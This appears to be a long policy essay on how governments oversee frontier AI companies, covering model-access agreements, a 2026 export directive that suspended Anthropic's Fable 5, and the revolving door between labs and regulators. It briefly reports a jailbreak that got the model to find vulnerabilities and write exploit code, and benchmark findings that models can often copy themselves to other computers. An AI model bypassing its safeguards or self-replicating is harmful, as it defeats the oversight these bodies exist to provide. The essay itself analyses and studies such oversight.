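In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and company supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. The agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react to a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that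 feature. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS faster than they did.

The Act kept delegation in place. Two months after it passed, the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The auditors made 14 recommendations, and their website still lists two as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to old designs, which is how the 737 got MCAS.

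### Where the comparison fails

The FAA could refuse a certificate but chose to share the certification work with manufacturers. AI lab employees do not sign anything on the government's behalf, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a certificate to withhold. Both bodies rely on the companies because they never had the authority that the FAA partly gave away. Congress could fix the FAA's position by amending an existing law, whereas an American or British AI regulator would first need new powers. The comparison fits the EU somewhat better because the Commission can already impose fines.

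Boeing's engineers knew things that the FAA did not, so a duty to disclose was a sensible remedy. But an AI laboratory can disclose everything it knows about a model and still be wrong about what the model can do. Aviation also benefits from decades of settled standards and from failures that are obvious, whereas harm from an AI model may be hard to trace to the model.

The case is also weak evidence that delegation usually ends badly. The inspector general describes the FAA's safety record as historically excellent, and the agency delegated throughout most of the period that record covers. The House committee examined Boeing's unit but no other manufacturer's. Critics of AI regulation can fairly use the 737 MAX to show that a powerful, experienced regulator may misunderstand the product it approves, but not that working with a company's experts makes this likely.

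### What a better-funded regulator gains

Supporters of regulation reply that governments decide how much their officials depend on companies. Britain is their best example. According to Rost, UK AISI had published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* by April 2026. The report found that frontier models succeeded in more than 60% of benchmark tasks on copying themselves to other computers, though the institute thought such copying remained unlikely in the real world for now. The report also found that models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with over ten years' experience. Companies mostly publish research on their own models and have little reason to describe the whole field, but a government body that tests the leading models can do so.

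The institute has also found specific flaws. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none from CAISI. This is what we would expect if money and staff reduced dependence. The evidence is modest, because the companies decide what goes into those documents, and the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments in June. Rost's study indirectly supports the same reply. He concedes that he cannot tell from his six cases whether oversight weakens because AI becomes more capable or because the institutions overseeing the most capable AI happen to be poorly designed.

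In-house capacity clearly helps a government assess models' capabilities and safeguards, because skilled people with full use of a model can reach their own conclusions. It helps much less in assessing how companies train models and use them internally. UK AISI says that its close collaborations with companies give it "privileged access" to their development methods. The companies can also withhold the models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, although the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute had the same staff and budget in both cases. Its funding meant it no longer had to rely on the companies' judgement, but it still needed their permission to test the models.

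Building public capacity can even create new dependence. Britain's plans for 2026 include a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. That is twice the government's contribution and about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The companies set the price of the credits, so the gift probably costs them much less than £200 million. The laboratory is not a regulator, but a minister deciding whether to confront either company would have to consider the effect on a public project that relies on its models.

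The state can get some information without the companies' help. Bollinger and colleagues propose watching for unusual network traffic and collecting conversations that users publish, and they note that one observatory has already documented hundreds of incidents from such transcripts. They admit that open sources cannot detect a loss of control reliably or in real time, and that nobody has tested their methods against a confirmed case. Britain's 2026 budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). An investigator who arrives after an attack can start from the victim's records, which the AI company does not control.

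CAISI's experience suggests that a lack of expertise is only part of the problem. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and says they seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it. Their results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The critics expect an ill-informed state to defer to the companies, but here the state employed experts, made little use of their work and still acted against a company.

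A legal right to inspect models, internal logs and training records need not cost much, but it would be of little use to an agency without staff who could understand them. The FAA had ample authority to question Boeing about MCAS, but it did not know enough about the system to ask the right questions before the first crash.

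## Agreements that give the state access to models

Model-access agreements with the laboratories give UK AISI and CAISI permission to test. The agreements began as a way for officials to measure what a model could do. In the summer of 2026 the American government also began to influence when companies released their models and who received them first, which is much closer to what the critics mean by fusion.

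### From signature to result

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, study with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The agreements are memoranda and are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

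In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older ones to match instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

An evaluation starts when the company gives the testers a new model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The version without full safeguards matters because a finished model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have helped. They can measure the ability first and then test how hard it is to get the same help from the finished product. Testers can work on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies, some of which may want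 to use the model themselves, can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The company receives the results as feedback and decides what to change and when to release the model. Officials keep the results as information about the technology. NIST adds that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with whether a model is safe. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a veto for CAISI, a deadline for its results, a right to publish them or any remedy if a company stops cooperating.

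These agreements can still lead to security fixes. According to NIST, CAISI and UK AISI together found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies published accounts of the improvements they made as a result.

The UK government publishes the text of its memoranda, and testing takes up only a small part of them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, signed all three: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

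| Agreement | Testing and research | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and with Anthropic, August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | Feedback on safety improvements |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | AI tools for public services, supply chains, support for start-ups |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | AI in government, including justice and defence, and infrastructure |
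| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority technical access to frontier models for UK AISI | A possible "Gemini for Government", a Gemini version based on England's school curriculum, tools for scientists |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release | Research on AI security, information about international competition |

All three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The one with Google DeepMind lasts 36 months. In it, the two sides state that signing will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for government business, and that neither intends to create a conflict of interest. The other two memoranda contain a shorter version of this clause. The clause may stop an official from rewarding cooperation with a contract, but it is unlikely to stop a minister who hopes to put Gemini into English schools from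 caring about a bad test result.

UK AISI signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind on the same day. It provides for shared data and ideas and for joint publications, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Publishing together is a little awkward when one party has to assess the other's product, though scientists often co-author papers.

A company can leave any of these agreements without a legal penalty, at least on the published terms. Anthropic's memorandum did not oblige it to offer UK AISI a test of Mythos 5.1, and it released the model without offering one. Leaving may be riskier in the United States, where the government has other ways to hurt a company. CAISI announced the May agreements a day after the New York Times reported that the White House was considering tighter oversight. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree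 to provide US government with early AI* suggests that companies signed because they had watched the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and did not want the same treatment. That is plausible, but its only evidence is the timing. The companies may also have wanted expert testing at public expense.

The Commerce Department removed the details from its website six days after the announcement, and the old link later led to CAISI's general site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

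### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on frontier models concerns those with advanced cyber capabilities. Such models can find weaknesses in software, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. So there is a good reason to give hospitals, banks and utilities access before everyone else, and someone has to choose which ones get it.

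Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a procedure. A classified test would measure a model's cyber abilities, and the NSA's director would decide whether those abilities made it a "covered frontier model". The company could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. Officials would have to accept conditions on how they used the model and what they disclosed about it.

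The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* summarises this as a request for access to new models 30 days before their general release. The order's wording differs slightly, as it sets 30 days as the maximum and counts them back from the release to trusted partners. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then the public.

Participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The order gives officials no instructions for what to do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. It also offers the companies little protection. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that officials have to share their assessments with a developer only "as appropriate", that they have no deadline to reply, and that a company has little chance of contesting the NSA's designation. Nobody can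 enforce the order against the government in court.

CAISI has a minor role, because the three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that some officials had pushed for the traditional security agencies to take charge.

The joint choice of partners matters more to the fusion argument than the 30 days. An official who helps pick a model's first customers shares responsibility for the launch and is no longer an outsider who only tests the model and reports on it. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get access to such models where appropriate. The government would then be judging products it had promised to pass on to others, so it would have something to lose by refusing one.

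### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

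Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody.

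A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the department did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately inform a company that it now needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards public restrictions, but it had never sent one as broad as this.

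Ten days earlier, Trump had denied creating any licensing requirement for AI models. The two acts do not strictly contradict each other, because his denial covered one section of the order and he left the agencies' existing powers alone. The government did not need a separate licensing law for AI as long as it could use export licensing law.

Anthropic said the directive was wrong but obeyed it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic was testing a flaw in its own product, with a lot of revenue at stake. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public. If only the safeguards kept those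 abilities from the public, officials had good reason to worry about a flaw in them.

A government can reasonably halt a product while it examines a flaw that turns out to be minor, but the way it did so here is harder to defend. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk a few months before, so some observers suspected that the company was being punished. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department could settle the matter by publishing the threat and what a company had to do about it.

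### How access came back

The administration seems to have wanted Fable back on the market almost as much as Anthropic did. David Sacks, who warned about corporate-government fusion that same month, wrote that the administration hoped for a fix and a return to general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with officials and trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

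Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He was claiming credit for the kind of approval that the June order did not require.

Anthropic announced several commitments to the government on the day the controls ended. It would:

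- give officials earlier access to important new models and to their safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside the government's testers
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on misuse before publication
- set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

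Anthropic presents this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and there is no evidence that officials made it a condition of lifting the controls. Still, a testing body that uses the computers and engineers of the company it tests depends on that company more than it did before. The two sides ended the dispute closer together than they had been in May. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

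Anthropic worked for ten weeks with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies as they developed the approach in the June order. This help did not protect it from a shutdown ten days after the president signed the order. That outcome fits neither fusion nor capture very well.

The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a weapon and was easy to discover. A shared scale would help, because in June the company and the government had no agreed measure of how serious Amazon's finding was. But officials who adopted it would be using the companies' criteria to decide when to step in, like the imaginary ministry that checked a laboratory's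 score but not its threshold.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

OpenAI went through a process very similar to the June procedure about five weeks before the agencies' deadline for having it ready. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and that Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, with a wider release planned within weeks. OpenAI says it limited the release at the government's request.

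Accounts differ on how far the government controlled the list. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent the names. Axios reported that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also describes about 20 "government-approved organizations", and adds that OpenAI disclosed neither their names nor their types. Sending officials the list just to inform them would have been a courtesy, but if they had to approve it, they were licensing customers without any law authorising them to do so.

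There is less doubt about Mythos 5, because Anthropic states in writing that it waited for the government's approval before restoring access for the American organisations it had chosen. The approval came on the same day as OpenAI's limited release. Anthropic also says it was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group of partners at home and abroad.

Neither company liked this. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed procedure. An established company can gain from fixed rules that burden its rivals, and can publicly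 ask for them at little risk. But a company benefiting from private favours would have no obvious reason to ask for published criteria, so these complaints are some evidence against the idea that the laboratories had lost the will to object.

### CAISI falls silent

Within days of the June order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed publishing by November. It also had no permanent head. One director had lasted only days, his successor had resigned within months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

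Two former officials with knowledge of the conversations told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim rests on their accounts, and it is unclear what "informally" means in practice.

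Some critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that such a small centre would benefit from the attention and might get more money. Both could happen. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company isn't trying to escape testing, although it may expect the centre to be friendly.

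Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects instead that the administration is turning model safety into a national security matter, which gives the executive discretion and secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The June order partly supports his view because its classified test covers only cyber abilities. A model that discriminated against job applicants or leaked medical records could still pass.

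The halt also weakens the best argument for access agreements. CAISI can still learn things about unreleased models that no outsider knows, but if it tells only the company and the White House, everyone else has to rely on their account of what it found.

### Voluntary, secret, revocable

Critics can argue that in the summer of 2026 officials and executives began deciding together, in private, who gets the most powerful technology. They can cite the clause on trusted partners, OpenAI's undisclosed list and a directive that the Commerce Department never explained in public. Supporters of access agreements can argue that in those months the American state had, for the first time, both information about unreleased models and leverage over the companies. They can point out that Anthropic shut down its flagship product on the evening it received an order it thought was mistaken, and changed the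 product before putting it back on sale.

CAISI's agreements gave officials information but no power. Officials' power came from export law, and CAISI's findings apparently had little influence on how they used it. The supporters would therefore be exaggerating if they called this a check that worked.

The critics' evidence comes from agreements with several questionable features at once, but not all of these features push towards fusion. British agreements are as voluntary as the American ones, yet there is no sign that they have led UK AISI to help choose any company's customers. The voluntary basis explains gaps in oversight, such as the untested release of Mythos 5.1. Hatheway is right that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, but weak oversight amounts to fusion only if the parties also need to keep each other happy.

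That need comes mainly from how easily each side can withdraw what it gives. A laboratory can stop sharing its models, and the Commerce Department could presumably impose a new licence requirement with another letter. The company therefore has to stay on good terms with the department, and the testing body has to stay on good terms with the laboratory. The pressure on companies would be much lower if the department could restrict a model only for stated reasons that the company could contest in court. Testers would still depend on the laboratory's goodwill until they had a legal right of access.

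Secrecy does the most harm, because outsiders cannot tell a justified decision from a favour or a punishment. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since nobody should publish a working method for breaking into hospital computers, and a public list of the first organisations to hold a powerful hacking tool might attract thieves. But without helping any attacker, the government could publish the legal basis of a restriction, the criteria for choosing early recipients and the number of models it has held back. If Congress passed a binding licensing law and officials applied it in secret, the public would know as little as it did in June. Publicity gives even a voluntary agreement some force, because a company would have to refuse a test openly.

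Britain's relative openness suggests that much of this secrecy is a choice, but the comparison is imperfect because UK AISI has no power to stop a release. It is unknown whether British ministers would let it publish as freely if a bad result could take a product off the market.

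## People who move between the laboratories and the state

Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them learned how at a company that builds one. A government that wants its own experts will probably hire some from the laboratories, and the laboratories will later hire some of them back. Critics call this movement the revolving door and usually treat it as one problem. Economists who have studied it in other industries distinguish several effects, including one that makes officials stricter.

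| Effect | What the official does | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| Favours | Goes easy on a company that might offer a job | Leniency towards likely employers, mostly while they are hiring |
| Shared outlook | Sees problems the way the industry sees them | Leniency towards the whole industry among officials who came from it, even if they never go back |
| Showing skill | Enforces hard to impress future employers | Officials who later leave are stricter than those who stay |

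The last effect is plausible because a law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants people who know how the regulator builds a case. Winning hard cases therefore makes a prosecutor more attractive to that firm.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

The best evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A patent application goes more or less at random to one of the examiners who handle its narrow field of technology. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file such applications and pay far better. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners' later jobs, which let them compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. An examiner who was generous to everyone would therefore not distort the result.

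Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. In the strictest comparison, the grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. Examiners also favoured other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points. This is consistent with job-seeking, because an examiner who wanted a job but could not know which firm would have a vacancy would be generous to several. The favouritism was strongest when firms were hiring and faded in recessions. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

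The paper says that an unspoken understanding, or even a social norm, would leave the same pattern as an explicit deal. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann teaches, goes further and presents the study as proof of a quid pro quo.

### Prosecutors and bank supervisors

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) found nearly the opposite in securities enforcement. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American stock markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms.

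When a case led to damages, the lawyers who later left had won more than the others, whereas we would expect milder outcomes if they had been doing favours. They were about as likely as their colleagues to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the company's chief executive. The strictest were those who went to firms specialising in defence against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a typical firm, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% higher damages. They had also made more criminal referrals and brought more charges against chief executives.

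The study also found some signs of favours. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms already full of former SEC staff. A more serious limit is that the researchers could see only cases the SEC had filed, and a lawyer who quietly drops an investigation leaves no court record. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this and found none, but Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

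deHaan and colleagues also made a rare direct test of shared outlook. They compared lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms with the rest and found no systematic difference in their results. The test was small, and it may say little about engineers, since lawyers are used to arguing for whoever employs them.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former employees of American bank regulators. They found that more officials left for the private sector when their agency was punishing banks severely, whereas fewer should have left if officials were using leniency to win jobs. The researchers suggest that officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge, which would give them a reason to favour such rules. They admit that the test is rather crude. Banks in trouble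 with a regulator also need people who understand it, so they may hire more of its staff regardless of what those staff did in office.

The CVs also show how hard it is for a regulator to keep staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for three years or more, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. The best-educated staff tended to leave soonest.

### What contacts are worth

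A company that hires a former official may want expertise, access to the official's old colleagues, or both. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by measuring what happened to the income of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress when that politician left office. The lobbyists knew as much about government as before but had lost a contact.

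Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office, a loss of about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The fall came within six months, and revenue was still about 20% down after three years. The fall was larger, at 36%, if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee. Lobbyists whose politician had sat on none of the main tax and spending committees had no measurable loss. Much of what clients paid for was therefore access to a particular person in power. The researchers did not measure whether clients got better laws in return.

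### Which effect to expect in AI

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI officials, but the older results give some idea of where to look. A patent examiner decides almost alone, because busy supervisors approve most decisions without much checking, and outsiders rarely notice one generous grant. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, works in open court against the firms that may later offer the lawyer a job.

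Someone who tests models for the government is in some ways closer to the lawyer. The laboratory receives the results, so a tester who breaks its safeguards shows that skill to a likely employer. Hoping for a job there could make the tester more thorough. An official who decides privately whether to restrict the model has less chance to show technical skill and more opportunity to do the laboratory a favour. Concern about favours should therefore focus on the people who act on test results, especially while the government keeps both the results and the decisions secret.

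### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. But a department official told The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

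A government has good reason to worry about an official who will judge a former employer's product. But the reports mention only Anthropic as the problem, although Burns had also worked for OpenAI. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the Pentagon, and some officials thought Burns was removed because of that feud, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, the White House was enforcing loyalty more than guarding against bias. In either case, Burns lost the job because of a connection with a leading laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government has lost the will to oppose such companies.

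His successor, Chris Fall, had no such connection. He had trained as a neuroscientist, spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that Fall was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had cut off in June. Choosing a director from outside the industry did not keep the centre at a distance from Anthropic, because the job involved dealing with the company. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the department gave no reason.

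### Investors in the White House

The White House was less strict about people who had invested in AI. David Sacks kept his role at his venture capital firm while he was Trump's AI and crypto adviser. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they sell the relevant investments or obtain a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers. Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI, came from Marc Andreessen's firm, as did Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025.

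Sacks gave up his formal post in March 2026 but kept advising from outside. By June he was stepping back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks warned that overzealous testing of models could slow their release. That warning could reflect a financial interest in AI companies or simply his free-market views. A waiver makes it harder to tell which, because it leaves the financial motive in place.

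His interests also differ from those of the laboratories. In July he attacked proposals to restrict Chinese models, arguing that the restrictions would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". A venture capitalist in government may favour the industry's smaller companies over its leaders, so the number of officials with a background in technology is weak evidence of which companies benefit.

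The Biden administration faced similar accusations. Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the administration, used a little-known law to bring in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, nine months before Anthropic released Claude, so the company had little established business for him to protect. The policies may reflect a shared outlook or arguments that persuaded both sides separately, and the funding alone cannot show which.

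### Towards the laboratories, and both at once

People have also moved from the state to the laboratories. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the National Security Agency. Two years later, Trump assigned the agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Nakasone's security expertise is an obvious reason to want him on the board, but the agency's new role also made his contacts there more valuable to OpenAI, much as a lobbyist benefits when a former boss joins the Finance Committee.

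Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, served on the frontier model working group that the state set up in 2024. In January 2026 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, and he later joined the company itself, according to Social Science Space (2026). The working group gave advice and had no power over Anthropic, but it helped California think about how to regulate such companies, which the state has tried harder to do than most governments.

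In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They included OpenAI's product chief and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. The four men kept their company jobs, so rules about what officials may do after leaving government could not address their conflicts of interest. The Army buys technology and does not regulate AI, but an executive who serves in it has two employers with an interest in the same products.

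### Keeping laboratory staff out or letting them in

A ban on hiring former laboratory staff would deprive a testing body of people who know how companies train models and use them internally. They would have a better idea of which logs to request and which reassuring answers to doubt.

Someone who moves from a laboratory into government may accept the laboratory's assumptions without noticing. A tester who spent years measuring whether models could help beginners make weapons may keep doing so in government and never ask whether they could help trained biologists. But people also leave laboratories because they disagree with them, so a former employee may be a laboratory's harshest critic in government.

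Officials usually recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer. This works well at an agency that oversees hundreds of companies but badly at one that oversees five. When the Commerce Department chose Burns as director, CAISI had announced testing agreements with only two laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had worked for both. Recusing himself from decisions about both companies would have left him little of CAISI's work to oversee.

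It helps more to hire from several laboratories, as Britain's institute does, and from universities and security firms. Former employees of different companies can challenge one another's habits, but they may all share the industry's broader assumptions, so some staff should come from outside the industry.

### Cooling-off periods, divestment and pay

A cooling-off period temporarily limits what officials may do after they leave office. At the SEC, former senior officials may not appear before the agency on a client's behalf for one year. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out that they can still advise colleagues behind the scenes. According to PBS, Sheila Bair, who headed the agency that insures American bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated.

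The lobbying study supports restrictions of this kind, because contacts lose their value once they leave office. A ban on contacting former colleagues would therefore reduce what a company gains by hiring an official and be a fairly small burden on the official, but it would not address an outlook that officials and companies share.

A ban on working for a laboratory at all is much more expensive. Suppose a specialist earns $200,000 in government and could earn $700,000 at a laboratory. If she has to spend a year in another job at her old salary, the ban costs her $500,000. Spread over two years of public service, that is a pay cut of $250,000 a year, more than her government salary. AI also changes so fast that a year away from frontier models would make her skills less useful. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding from their results that governments should restrict later employment,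 since a ban can deter talented applicants and remove a reason to work hard.

An official who has sold all shares in a company loses no money if blocking a model lowers the company's value. Divestment doesn't remove the hope of a future job there, but it is still worth requiring of anyone with power over a release. The rule is harder to apply to shares in private laboratories or stakes in venture funds, which have no ready market, and a researcher who must sell before a company goes public may give up a fortune. A waiver avoids these problems by letting the official keep the investment, but it also gives up the protection. A government that grants one should at least publish it and say which decisions the official will stay out of.

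Higher pay is the only one of these measures that makes recruitment easier. It would not match what a laboratory can offer in shares, but it could persuade some people to stay longer. Officials who expect to stay have less reason to please a future employer. Paying 100 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget.

The patent study also suggests a cheaper safeguard. Examiners could do favours partly because nobody seriously checked their decisions. A testing body could have the most important tests repeated by a second team whose former employers differ from the first team's. It could also require officials who overrule a result to record their reasons.

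## Defence and intelligence contracts

A government that buys a laboratory's models and uses them every day has a stake in them, even if its officials own no shares in the laboratory and want no jobs there. Analysts come to rely on a model and contractors build software around it, so replacing it takes new security checks and months of rewriting. An order to withdraw the model for safety reasons would interrupt the government's own work.

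In the threshold model, most of that interruption belongs in *T*, the cost to the state that an independent regulator would ignore. But if soldiers lose a tool in the middle of a war, the public also loses something, so part of the interruption belongs in *L*. The American military has already used frontier models in combat. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

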